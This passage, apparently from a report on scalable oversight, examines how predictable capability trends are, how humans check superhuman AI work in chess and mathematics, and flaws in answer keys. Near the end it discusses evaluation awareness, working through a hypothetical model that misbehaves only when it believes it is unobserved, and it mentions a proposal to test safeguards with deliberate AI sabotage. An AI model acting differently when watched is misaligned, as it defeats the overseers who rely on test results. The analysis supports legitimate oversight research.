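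### Loss is easier to predict than ability

The most dependable trend is in training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Loss falls as a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same percentage of the loss that more training can still remove. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, note that such curves span more than seven orders of magnitude. Burns and colleagues' models covered about as wide a range of compute, yet performance gap recovered (PGR) rose with student size on some tasks and fell on others.

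Performance on particular tasks has been harder to predict. Wei and colleagues collected examples of emergent abilities, which larger models have and smaller ones lack. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then jumped well above chance at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion.

A flat trend can also mislead people who have a good explanation for it. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and suggested training a different type of model of similar size. But Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design and was trained with about eight times the compute, scored above chance.

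Training techniques can change from harmful to helpful as models grow. In one study that Wei and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions hurt the performance of models with up to 8 billion parameters and helped only models trained with about 14 times as much compute. Similarly, Burns and colleagues' confidence loss slightly hurt smaller students and greatly helped the largest. Someone who had tested either technique only on small models would have rejected it. Keeping an oversight method that stops working at larger scales would be a more dangerous error.

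### How a metric can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, and *p* rises smoothly as loss falls. If the answer has *L* tokens and only a perfect answer counts, then

accuracy ≈ *p*^*L*.

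This treats errors as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge isn't quite true. The same formula applies to any task in which every step has to be right. For a task with 30 steps, it gives:

| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Whole tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 therefore raises task success from 4% to 74%. As models improved, the number of wrong steps would fall steadily, but the number of completed tasks would stay near zero and then jump. Small test sets exaggerate this jump. Given 100 tasks, the model in the first row would have an 88% chance of completing none, and researchers might conclude that it lacked the ability altogether.

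Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted the edits needed to correct each answer instead of requiring an exact match, performance improved smoothly with model size. With larger test sets, even the small models were better than chance on the original metric. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that was the source of many of the claimed jumps. Over 92% of those jumps appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. They also produced a jump themselves by counting an image as correctly reconstructed only if its error was below a cutoff.

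Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this argument. They agreed that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual improvement, but called this an incomplete explanation because jumps also occur on classification tasks with a single answer. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring is itself a step function, since the answer flips from wrong to right when the correct option's probability overtakes the others. They don't claim that real jumps never happen. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) starts from their criticism and reports discontinuous behavior even in continuous measures of what happens inside small models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

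### What a supervisor needs to predict

The dispute matters less for oversight, because the same arithmetic applies to the supervisor. Suppose a reviewer has to follow a 30-step argument and will reach the wrong verdict after misjudging any one step. If the reviewer's accuracy on each step falls from 0.99 to 0.90 as the student's arguments get harder, the share of correct verdicts falls from 74% to 4%. Schaeffer and colleagues would rightly say that the reviewer's skill declined gradually, but anyone who relied on the verdicts would still find that they had gone from mostly right to almost always wrong.

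In principle, developers could forecast the smooth quantity and calculate the rest, but the forecast would have to be very accurate. If they predict a per-step accuracy of 0.97 and are off by up to 0.01, the success rate on whole arguments could be anywhere from 29% to 55%. They would also have to know how many steps matter and how often errors coincide. In six of Wei and colleagues' tasks, loss on the right answers improved while accuracy was flat, but they couldn't use this to predict the scale at which accuracy would start to rise.

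Smooth metrics still depend on ground truth, so switching to one doesn't extend the range of gaps researchers can test. Within that range, though, a smoother metric could give earlier warning. Experimenters could record how confident a judge is in the correct answer, as Michael and colleagues did in their debates, and look for a decline before many verdicts change. This works only if human confidence declines gradually. A judge who is either convinced or unconvinced would produce a jump on any metric, and Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no studies measuring whether human judgment has thresholds.

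### Curves with breaks

Some trends do bend, whatever the metric, and a formula can allow for this. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws into one curve. With a single break, the curve is

*y* = *a* + *bx*^(−*c*₀) · [1 + (*x*/*d*)^(1/*f*)]^(−*c*₁*f*),

where *x* is the scale, such as the amount of training data, and *y* is the error. Far below *d*, the expression in brackets is close to 1, which leaves an ordinary power law with exponent *c*₀. Far above *d*, the exponent becomes *c*₀ + *c*₁. The constant *f* determines how sharp the change is.

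Caballero and colleagues fitted this formula and four older ones to results at smaller scales, then compared how well each predicted results at larger scales. Theirs was the most accurate on 69% of image classification tasks and 75% of language tasks, while the next best was the most accurate on only 14% and 10%. One of their successful extrapolations reached scales more than 100,000 times larger than any used in the fit, so a trend with breaks can still be predictable.

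But the fit has to include data from around the break. The researchers trained small models to add four-digit numbers, with more than 1,000 runs for each amount of training data. The error began to fall much faster at about 415 training examples, but they could predict the rest of the curve only if they had results from training sets of at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed data from 415 examples, almost exactly at the break. They conclude that no current method can extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data.

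Collecting results past the break takes only some more computing time for addition, but for oversight it would mean building students that their supervisors have begun to fail to oversee, and having an answer key good enough to reveal the failures. Fitting the curve also takes a lot of data, because a curve with one break has six constants and each additional break adds three. Engels and colleagues had 14 models in total for their Elo curves, and far fewer than a thousand runs to average out the noise.

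### How often simple curves hold

Irregular trends were common among the 46 tasks that *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined from an earlier study, which had trained language models at many scales. On 18 of the tasks (39%), performance followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the model's loss on held-out text. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied too noisily, showed no trend, or improved in a jump.

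Changing the setup could also change the trend. On one reading comprehension test, models trained on one collection of web text looked better than models trained on another when the researchers plotted scores against loss on ordinary text. The order reversed when they plotted the same scores against loss on computer code. The choice of unit for a capability gap could affect an oversight trend in the same way.

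Lourie and colleagues also compared two studies that shared ten tasks and found different trends on three of them. A test of common sense gave a clean curve in one study and an irregular one in the other, where the questions had fewer answer choices. A test of yes-or-no questions showed a trend in one study but not in the other, where the models covered too narrow a range of loss to reveal it. A flat line in an oversight experiment could likewise mean only that the capability gaps tested were too similar.

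The 39% isn't the probability that an oversight trend will hold, because the tasks were not a random sample, and Lourie and colleagues say their finding concerns current practice, which better methods might improve. PGR may be harder to project than a single score, because both the student's score and the ceiling change as models grow. Suppose the supervisor scores 60, and the forecasts are 79 for the student and 98 for the ceiling. If each forecast can be off by two points, PGR could be from 0.43 to 0.58, and the shortfall from 15 to 23 points.

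Two papers help to explain when projections succeed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss have similar abilities if their pretraining data have the same composition, even when their architectures differ. But the relationship between loss and a given ability isn't always predictable, and sometimes changes direction. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which accuracy followed simple power laws in compute under controlled conditions. It adds that post-training can shift performance substantially without any change in pretraining compute.

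Oversight conditions are seldom this controlled. Developers change their data and training methods between generations, and a human supervisor isn't part of the student's model family. Projection methods are also least tested on the tasks of most interest. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), researchers had not tried earlier methods on difficult reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming.

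### Which years to fit

Even when a simple curve fits well, the forecast depends on which data are used. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, expressed as the time human experts need for it. In 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 207 days since 2019. In January 2026, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 (METR, 2026). Over two years, the first rate would multiply the horizon by about 11.5 and the second by about 290.

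Part of this difference comes from a change in the test, because METR had added and removed tasks. Its January table separates the two effects:

| Models included in the fit | Doubling time, old tasks | Growth over two years | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 13 times | 196.5 days | 13 times |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 21 times | 130.8 days | 48 times |
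| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 104 times | 88.6 days | 302 times |

The growth figures follow from the doubling times, and the last one exceeds 290 only because METR rounds 88.6 days to 89. The new tasks roughly triple the forecast in the bottom row, but the choice of starting year matters more, raising the forecast 8-fold on the old tasks and 23-fold on the new ones. The forecasts also carry statistical uncertainty. For models since 2023 on the new tasks, METR's confidence interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to growth of between 23 and 113 times.

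A trend fitted to a long window uses more data but assumes that the pace never changed, while one fitted to a short window adapts to a change but may mistake a brief spurt for a lasting trend. In this case, the long window did worse. Its doubling time of 207 days implies growth of about 2.5 times in nine months, but horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, according to a METR (2026) note on the method's limitations. METR had warned in 2025 that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had few data points.

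Later corrections changed the measured trend less than the choice of window did. In March 2026, METR (2026) fixed a statistical mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow. The correction lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% and affected those for older models less. If the last point in a two-year trend falls by 20% and the first doesn't change, 302-fold growth becomes 242-fold, and the doubling time rises from 89 days to 92.

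The choice of tasks is a larger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. When METR left out the tasks whose solutions are public, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so the trend is now hardest to measure for the most capable models.

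Reliability is another thing people might have to extrapolate. A 50% success rate is far too low for most oversight, but METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks and be much more sensitive to flawed ones. Its fitted curve does imply a value:

horizon at success rate *p* = *h* · (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. If a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.2 hours, its 99% horizon comes out at 21 seconds. If the 80% horizon is really 2.4 hours, the 99% horizon is three and a half minutes, or ten times as long. METR found that reasonable alternative curves could double recent models' 80% horizons, so an error of this size is plausible. Oversight experiments that measure success rates of 70% or 80% would have the same trouble forecasting when failures become rare enough to tolerate.

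### How fast the gap widens

If unaided human supervisors stay roughly as capable as they are now, the capability gap will grow as fast as the models improve. If experiments showed that an oversight method keeps working until models can do tasks ten times as long as they can today, models would reach that limit in about 23 months if task length doubles every 207 days, or in under 10 months if it doubles every 89 days. A developer needs to forecast both the gap at which oversight fails and the date at which models reach it. If the limit could be anywhere between 10 and 100 times today's task length, then across both doubling times the date could be anywhere from 10 months to almost four years away.

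Time horizons are an imperfect measure of this gap. METR mostly uses software tasks that a program can score, which least need a human judge. METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when it scored their work as a whole instead of with automatic tests. The gap on work that people have to judge may therefore be smaller and may be widening at a different rate. AI assistance could also make supervisors more capable, if they can trust the assistant.

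The pace also determines how quickly oversight results go out of date. Over a year, the horizon grows 3.4-fold at the slower rate and 17-fold at the faster one. If a sandwiching experiment took a year from recruiting judges to publishing results, the best models by then could, at the faster rate, do tasks 17 times as long as the overseen model could.

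## Observations where AI already exceeds its human checkers

In a few fields, AI systems already outperform the best people, yet people can sometimes still tell whether the AI's work is right. These cases are the closest available to direct evidence about oversight at superhuman capability gaps. How well they generalize depends on what evidence the checkers had for judging the work.

### Chess and Go

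Chess programs have been stronger than any person for about two decades, and Go programs for about one. A grandmaster can still check some of a program's moves, such as one that begins a forced win, by playing through the possible replies. Many strong moves can't be confirmed this way, because they improve the position slightly and their benefit appears dozens of moves later. A typical chess position offers about 30 legal moves, so looking five moves ahead for each side means considering some 600 trillion sequences. An expert who dislikes such a move will usually assume the program is right, and so isn't overseeing it.

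Teaching can close part of this gap. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the game by playing against itself. The concepts seemed to go beyond existing human knowledge. The researchers taught them to four top grandmasters, who got better at solving positions illustrating them. So people may be able to learn some things they don't yet know how to judge. But these students were among the best players in the world, and solving a position is a different skill from noticing that an adviser has deliberately recommended a bad move.

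Researchers could also use chess to study dishonest advice. Suppose a player rated 1200 faces an opponent rated 1600. Under the Elo formula, the player has a 9% chance of winning alone and a 91% chance when following an honest adviser rated 2000. An experimenter could add two equally strong advisers who argue for losing moves, without telling the player which adviser is honest. The player's win rate would show how much the player still benefits from the honest adviser, and it could fall below 9% if the advice did more harm than good overall. The experimenter could make the advisers as strong as any program available and still score every game.

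Such a player would need to be very reliable, because one bad move can lose a game. A player who rejects 19 out of 20 bad suggestions will still accept at least one about half the time when given 14 of them.

These games are easier to oversee than most work because the rules determine who won, just as reliably in a superhuman game as in a beginner's. If one program wins 64 of 100 games against another, with no draws, even someone who understands none of the moves can be fairly sure it is the stronger player. Researchers can also replay a game thousands of times, which nobody can do with an economic policy.

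*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) groups game results with the output of a program when it runs and the verdict of a formal proof checker. All three can replace human judgment of each new attempt. Creative writing and complex agent tasks may have several good outcomes, whose quality depends on context or distant consequences. Reward models can score such work, but the paper warns that as feedback relies less on independent evidence, it becomes easier to exploit and its errors are more likely to be correlated.

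### The 722 manuscripts

Until recently, someone usually had to read a proof to find out whether it was valid. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a test for AI systems made up of ten lemmas from their current research. Scientific American reported that experts soon began to question some solutions that had at first looked credible, and that proper vetting would take days. OpenAI tried all ten problems and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026), experts eventually judged about five of OpenAI's solutions correct.

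On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems and form 372 families of related results. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step.

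OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722 of them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, with changes including repaired proofs, corrected statements and clearer assumptions. Accounts differ on who found the problems. OpenAI credited an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, says experts spotted the error behind the withdrawals.

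The 17 affected manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the number of errors found in one day is a poor guide to how many remain. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without a Lean proof, but the counts above don't give separate error rates for results with and without one.

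A rough calculation shows how much error rates could differ between results with Lean proofs and those without. Suppose OpenAI's review passed every correct solution and 1% of the wrong ones. With 4,000 problems and 372 published results, about 37 of the published results, or one in ten, would be wrong. If the Lean proofs establish what they are supposed to, all 37 would be among the roughly 216 results without one, making about one in six of those wrong. The 1% is only an illustration, but a small chance of missing an error matters more whenever a model makes thousands of attempts and its developer publishes only the apparent successes. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

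Outside experts can't easily make up for a lenient review, because some of the manuscripts are very hard to read. A mathematician writing in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who looked up the paper on one of his favorite problems and found it unintelligible. A badly written proof may still be correct, but checking it for errors takes longer.

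On October 26, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, rests on a sound mathematical footing. Outsiders cannot yet read the 1,147-page proof because a committee of five physicists is keeping it private until they are convinced it is correct, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

### AI reviewers for proofs without Lean

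There are too few experts to read everything, so other AI systems do much of the checking. Liu describes one such system, OSVerify, which he helped develop. One agent breaks a proof into parts and proposes possible errors, and a second agent judges whether each error is real. The design relies on the observation that an error is easier to confirm than to find.

Its developers deliberately tested it with weak models to imitate problems that a checker can't reliably judge. The table shows the share of invalid proofs that each method rejected while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of valid ones.

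| Method | Putnam competition problems | Hard2Verify benchmark | First Proof problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI judge | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 AI judgments | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained second agent | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

On two of the three sets, a single judge could meet the 5% limit only by accepting everything. The structured method did much better with the same underlying model, so a checker's procedure can matter a great deal even when its ability is fixed. But even the best version accepted more than a third of the invalid First Proof solutions. The three sets differ in more than difficulty, so the table doesn't show how quickly performance declines as the gap widens.

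Using stronger models, OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of the eleven OpenAI preprints it examined. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own review had missed, but the papers' main conclusions survived revision. These results don't show how many mistakes OSVerify missed.

Another of Liu's cases shows that repeated checks can be misleading. He and two colleagues used AI tools to write a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. An early draft passed twelve rounds of review by two Claude models and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra. OSVerify then found an error in it using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

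If each of the twelve rounds had had an independent 30% chance of catching the error, all twelve would have missed it only 1.4% of the time. More likely, the reviewers had a much smaller chance of catching this error, or tended to miss it for the same reasons. Goel and colleagues found that capable models increasingly make similar mistakes, which suggests the second explanation is at least plausible. One case that Liu selected can't show how common this is, but twelve clean reviews from similar models deserve less weight than twelve independent ones.

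### What a Lean proof establishes

The most striking check so far was of a proof too long for anyone to read. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean.

The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), declared full confidence in it the next day. They had checked four things:

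- The formal statement really was the Riemann hypothesis. It came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it.
- The code compiled without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem that the code proved was exactly the statement in Mathlib, according to two independent comparison tools.
- Several independently written proof checkers accepted the proof.

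The checkers also guarded against tampering. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they worked on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files couldn't affect the result. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reported that someone also rebuilt the project on an isolated machine and got the same file of more than 61 billion bytes.

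Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet. Alpöge said he hadn't mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. The gap was therefore qualitative for every human expert, yet people confirmed the result within a day.

They could do so because the check didn't depend on the capability gap. A proof checker only tests whether each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. A more capable prover may write a longer proof, but the rules don't become harder to apply. People only had to understand the statement being proved, which was short and already familiar.

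Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives another reason to trust Lean. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written its core checker in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another. Language models trained on similar text don't have the same kind of independence.

A valid Lean proof does not show that a written explanation accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof of this, which factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. At *x* = 0, that factorization gives −1, while the polynomial equals 1. ChatGPT used the correct factorization without mentioning the change and returned a valid Lean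 proof, which confirmed the claim but not the original argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. At one point, OpenAI's paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function. The Lean code needs five and reaches its weaker bound by a different calculation. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean code doesn't show the paper to be right, but they don't claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the code probably reflects a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

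Checking that a translation is faithful can be harder than checking the proof. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities of written mathematics in every case. This is a worst-case result, so experts can still compare a particular paper with its code. But a supervisor who relies on the explanation, for example to decide whether a method is safe to reuse, still needs a way to check that explanation.

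### Errors in the statement

When a proof is formally checked, much of the remaining risk lies in the formal statement, which people often have to write. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 theorems that specialists translated into Lean by hand and reviewed. AI models then searched for mistakes and found them in the translations of 11 theorems (22%). Another seven theorems (14%) were false as stated in the published papers, which had omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one.

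The creators reviewed the models' findings by hand and corrected the statements before release. This is encouraging because people could confirm errors that they had missed and a more thorough checker had found. But it also shows that a valid Lean proof of a newly written statement may prove something slightly different from what the statement's author meant. This risk was much lower for the Riemann hypothesis, since many experts had already examined its formal statement.

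Outside mathematics, the hardest part may be stating what to prove. A formal checker could confirm that a program never writes to a protected file, if someone has specified the file and what counts as writing to it. No comparably short statement captures what it means for a large program to be safe to run, and even a perfect proof checker won't help much with a requirement that people can't state precisely.

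### Errors in the answer key

Most oversight experiments take their ground truth from people, and recent corrections show that those answers become unreliable near the limit of human expertise. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, corrected errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. The sandwiching experiments rely on experts for the answer key, so similar errors could affect their results even before the experts reach the limit of what they can judge.

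OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, found a similar problem in the tests that decide whether a solution works. At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks it examined had tests that rejected correct solutions. These tasks weren't typical, because OpenAI had chosen ones that models often failed, and a test that rejects correct solutions will cause such failures.

The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark because the audit selected tasks that models often failed. The 138 audited tasks were 27.6% of a set of 500, so the roughly 82 with confirmed flaws make up at least 16% of the set. The true share is higher if the other tasks also have flawed tests. Tests that are too lenient, which are the more dangerous kind for oversight, accept wrong solutions, so models tend to pass them and an audit of frequent failures will mostly miss them.

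Errors in an answer key don't affect performance gap recovered (PGR) if they change every score by the same proportion. They do distort PGR when the supervisor makes the same errors as the people who wrote the key, which could easily happen if both learned the subject from the same textbooks.

Take a test of 100 questions whose key is wrong on ten. The supervisor makes the same ten mistakes as the key, whereas the student, and the model that sets the ceiling, get all ten right:

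| | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct answers | 60 | 80 | 95 | 0.57 |
| Answers that match the key | 70 | 70 | 85 | 0 |

The student is 20 points better than its supervisor but appears no better. A plot of PGR could therefore show a break caused by the answer key rather than the oversight method. A flawed key can also make failed oversight look successful, because a student that repeated the experts' mistakes would get credit for them.

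Stronger models can help correct an answer key, as they did for the *Annals* theorems, and an error that a model finds may be easy for a person to confirm. This works only for mistakes that people can recognize once shown. It also makes the key less independent, since a model that helps write the answers may later take the test.

### Tests that stop representing use

Even a perfect answer key only lets checkers measure how a model behaves during the test, and models sometimes recognize that they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, reported that this recognition, called evaluation awareness, rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. The result comes from a single run, and a model that recognizes a test doesn't necessarily behave differently because of it.

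If a model behaved better when it recognized a test, the measured trend could improve while its behavior in use stayed the same. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 2% of tests, its measured rate of misbehavior is 4.9%. The measured rate falls to 4.0% if it recognizes 20.6% of tests, and to 0.5% if it recognizes 90%. Plotting these rates against capability would show a tenfold improvement, even though the rate in situations the model takes to be real stayed at 5%.

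Reading a model's reasoning is one way to notice this, but in September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor.

Mathematics and games are partly protected from this problem, because a Lean proof or a checkmate is valid whether or not the model expected anyone to check it. With most other work, a good result on a sample supports confidence in the rest only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is checking.

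### What laboratories use

Evidence from oversight in daily use would be the most relevant, but little of it is public. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* claims that no frontier laboratory has a documented scalable oversight protocol in production. This claim concerns what laboratories have published, so it doesn't show that they use no such methods. It is also most plausible if "protocol" means a defined procedure such as debate or nested oversight, rather than any use of AI to check AI.

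Laboratories clearly use AI to check AI's work. The paper quotes an OpenAI researcher known as roon, who says there is no real choice but to have another copy of Astra read Astra's work. Another OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. The creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, describes a process that relies on automatic reviews and limits on what agents receive as input, with people stepping in only for exceptions. Leike's account of Claude reading most of his team's transcripts is consistent with this.

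AI-assisted oversight is already in use, often without published figures for how many errors it misses. The failures of OpenAI's internal review of its mathematics are known because outsiders could read the manuscripts, but they can't read a laboratory's private code.

Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work as of August 2026, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, redirects it and approves the result. *Comprehension Audits* points out that this person doesn't have to understand the work, and argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm reviewers long before any single piece is beyond an expert's understanding. The OpenAI manuscripts are an example, because hundreds arrived at once, though many might be readable with enough time.

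The paper's remedy is to have independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of work, without AI assistance, and to halt the work if nobody can explain it. This would test whether supervisors still understand what they approve. It wouldn't help with something like the Riemann proof, which nobody yet understands, though it may be among the most thoroughly checked results in mathematics.

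The paper describes proposals by Chan and colleagues to measure oversight more directly. In one, a laboratory would instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments and see whether the laboratory's normal safeguards caught the attempt. Another is to review past defects to see how long each took to find and how much human and automated review it had received.
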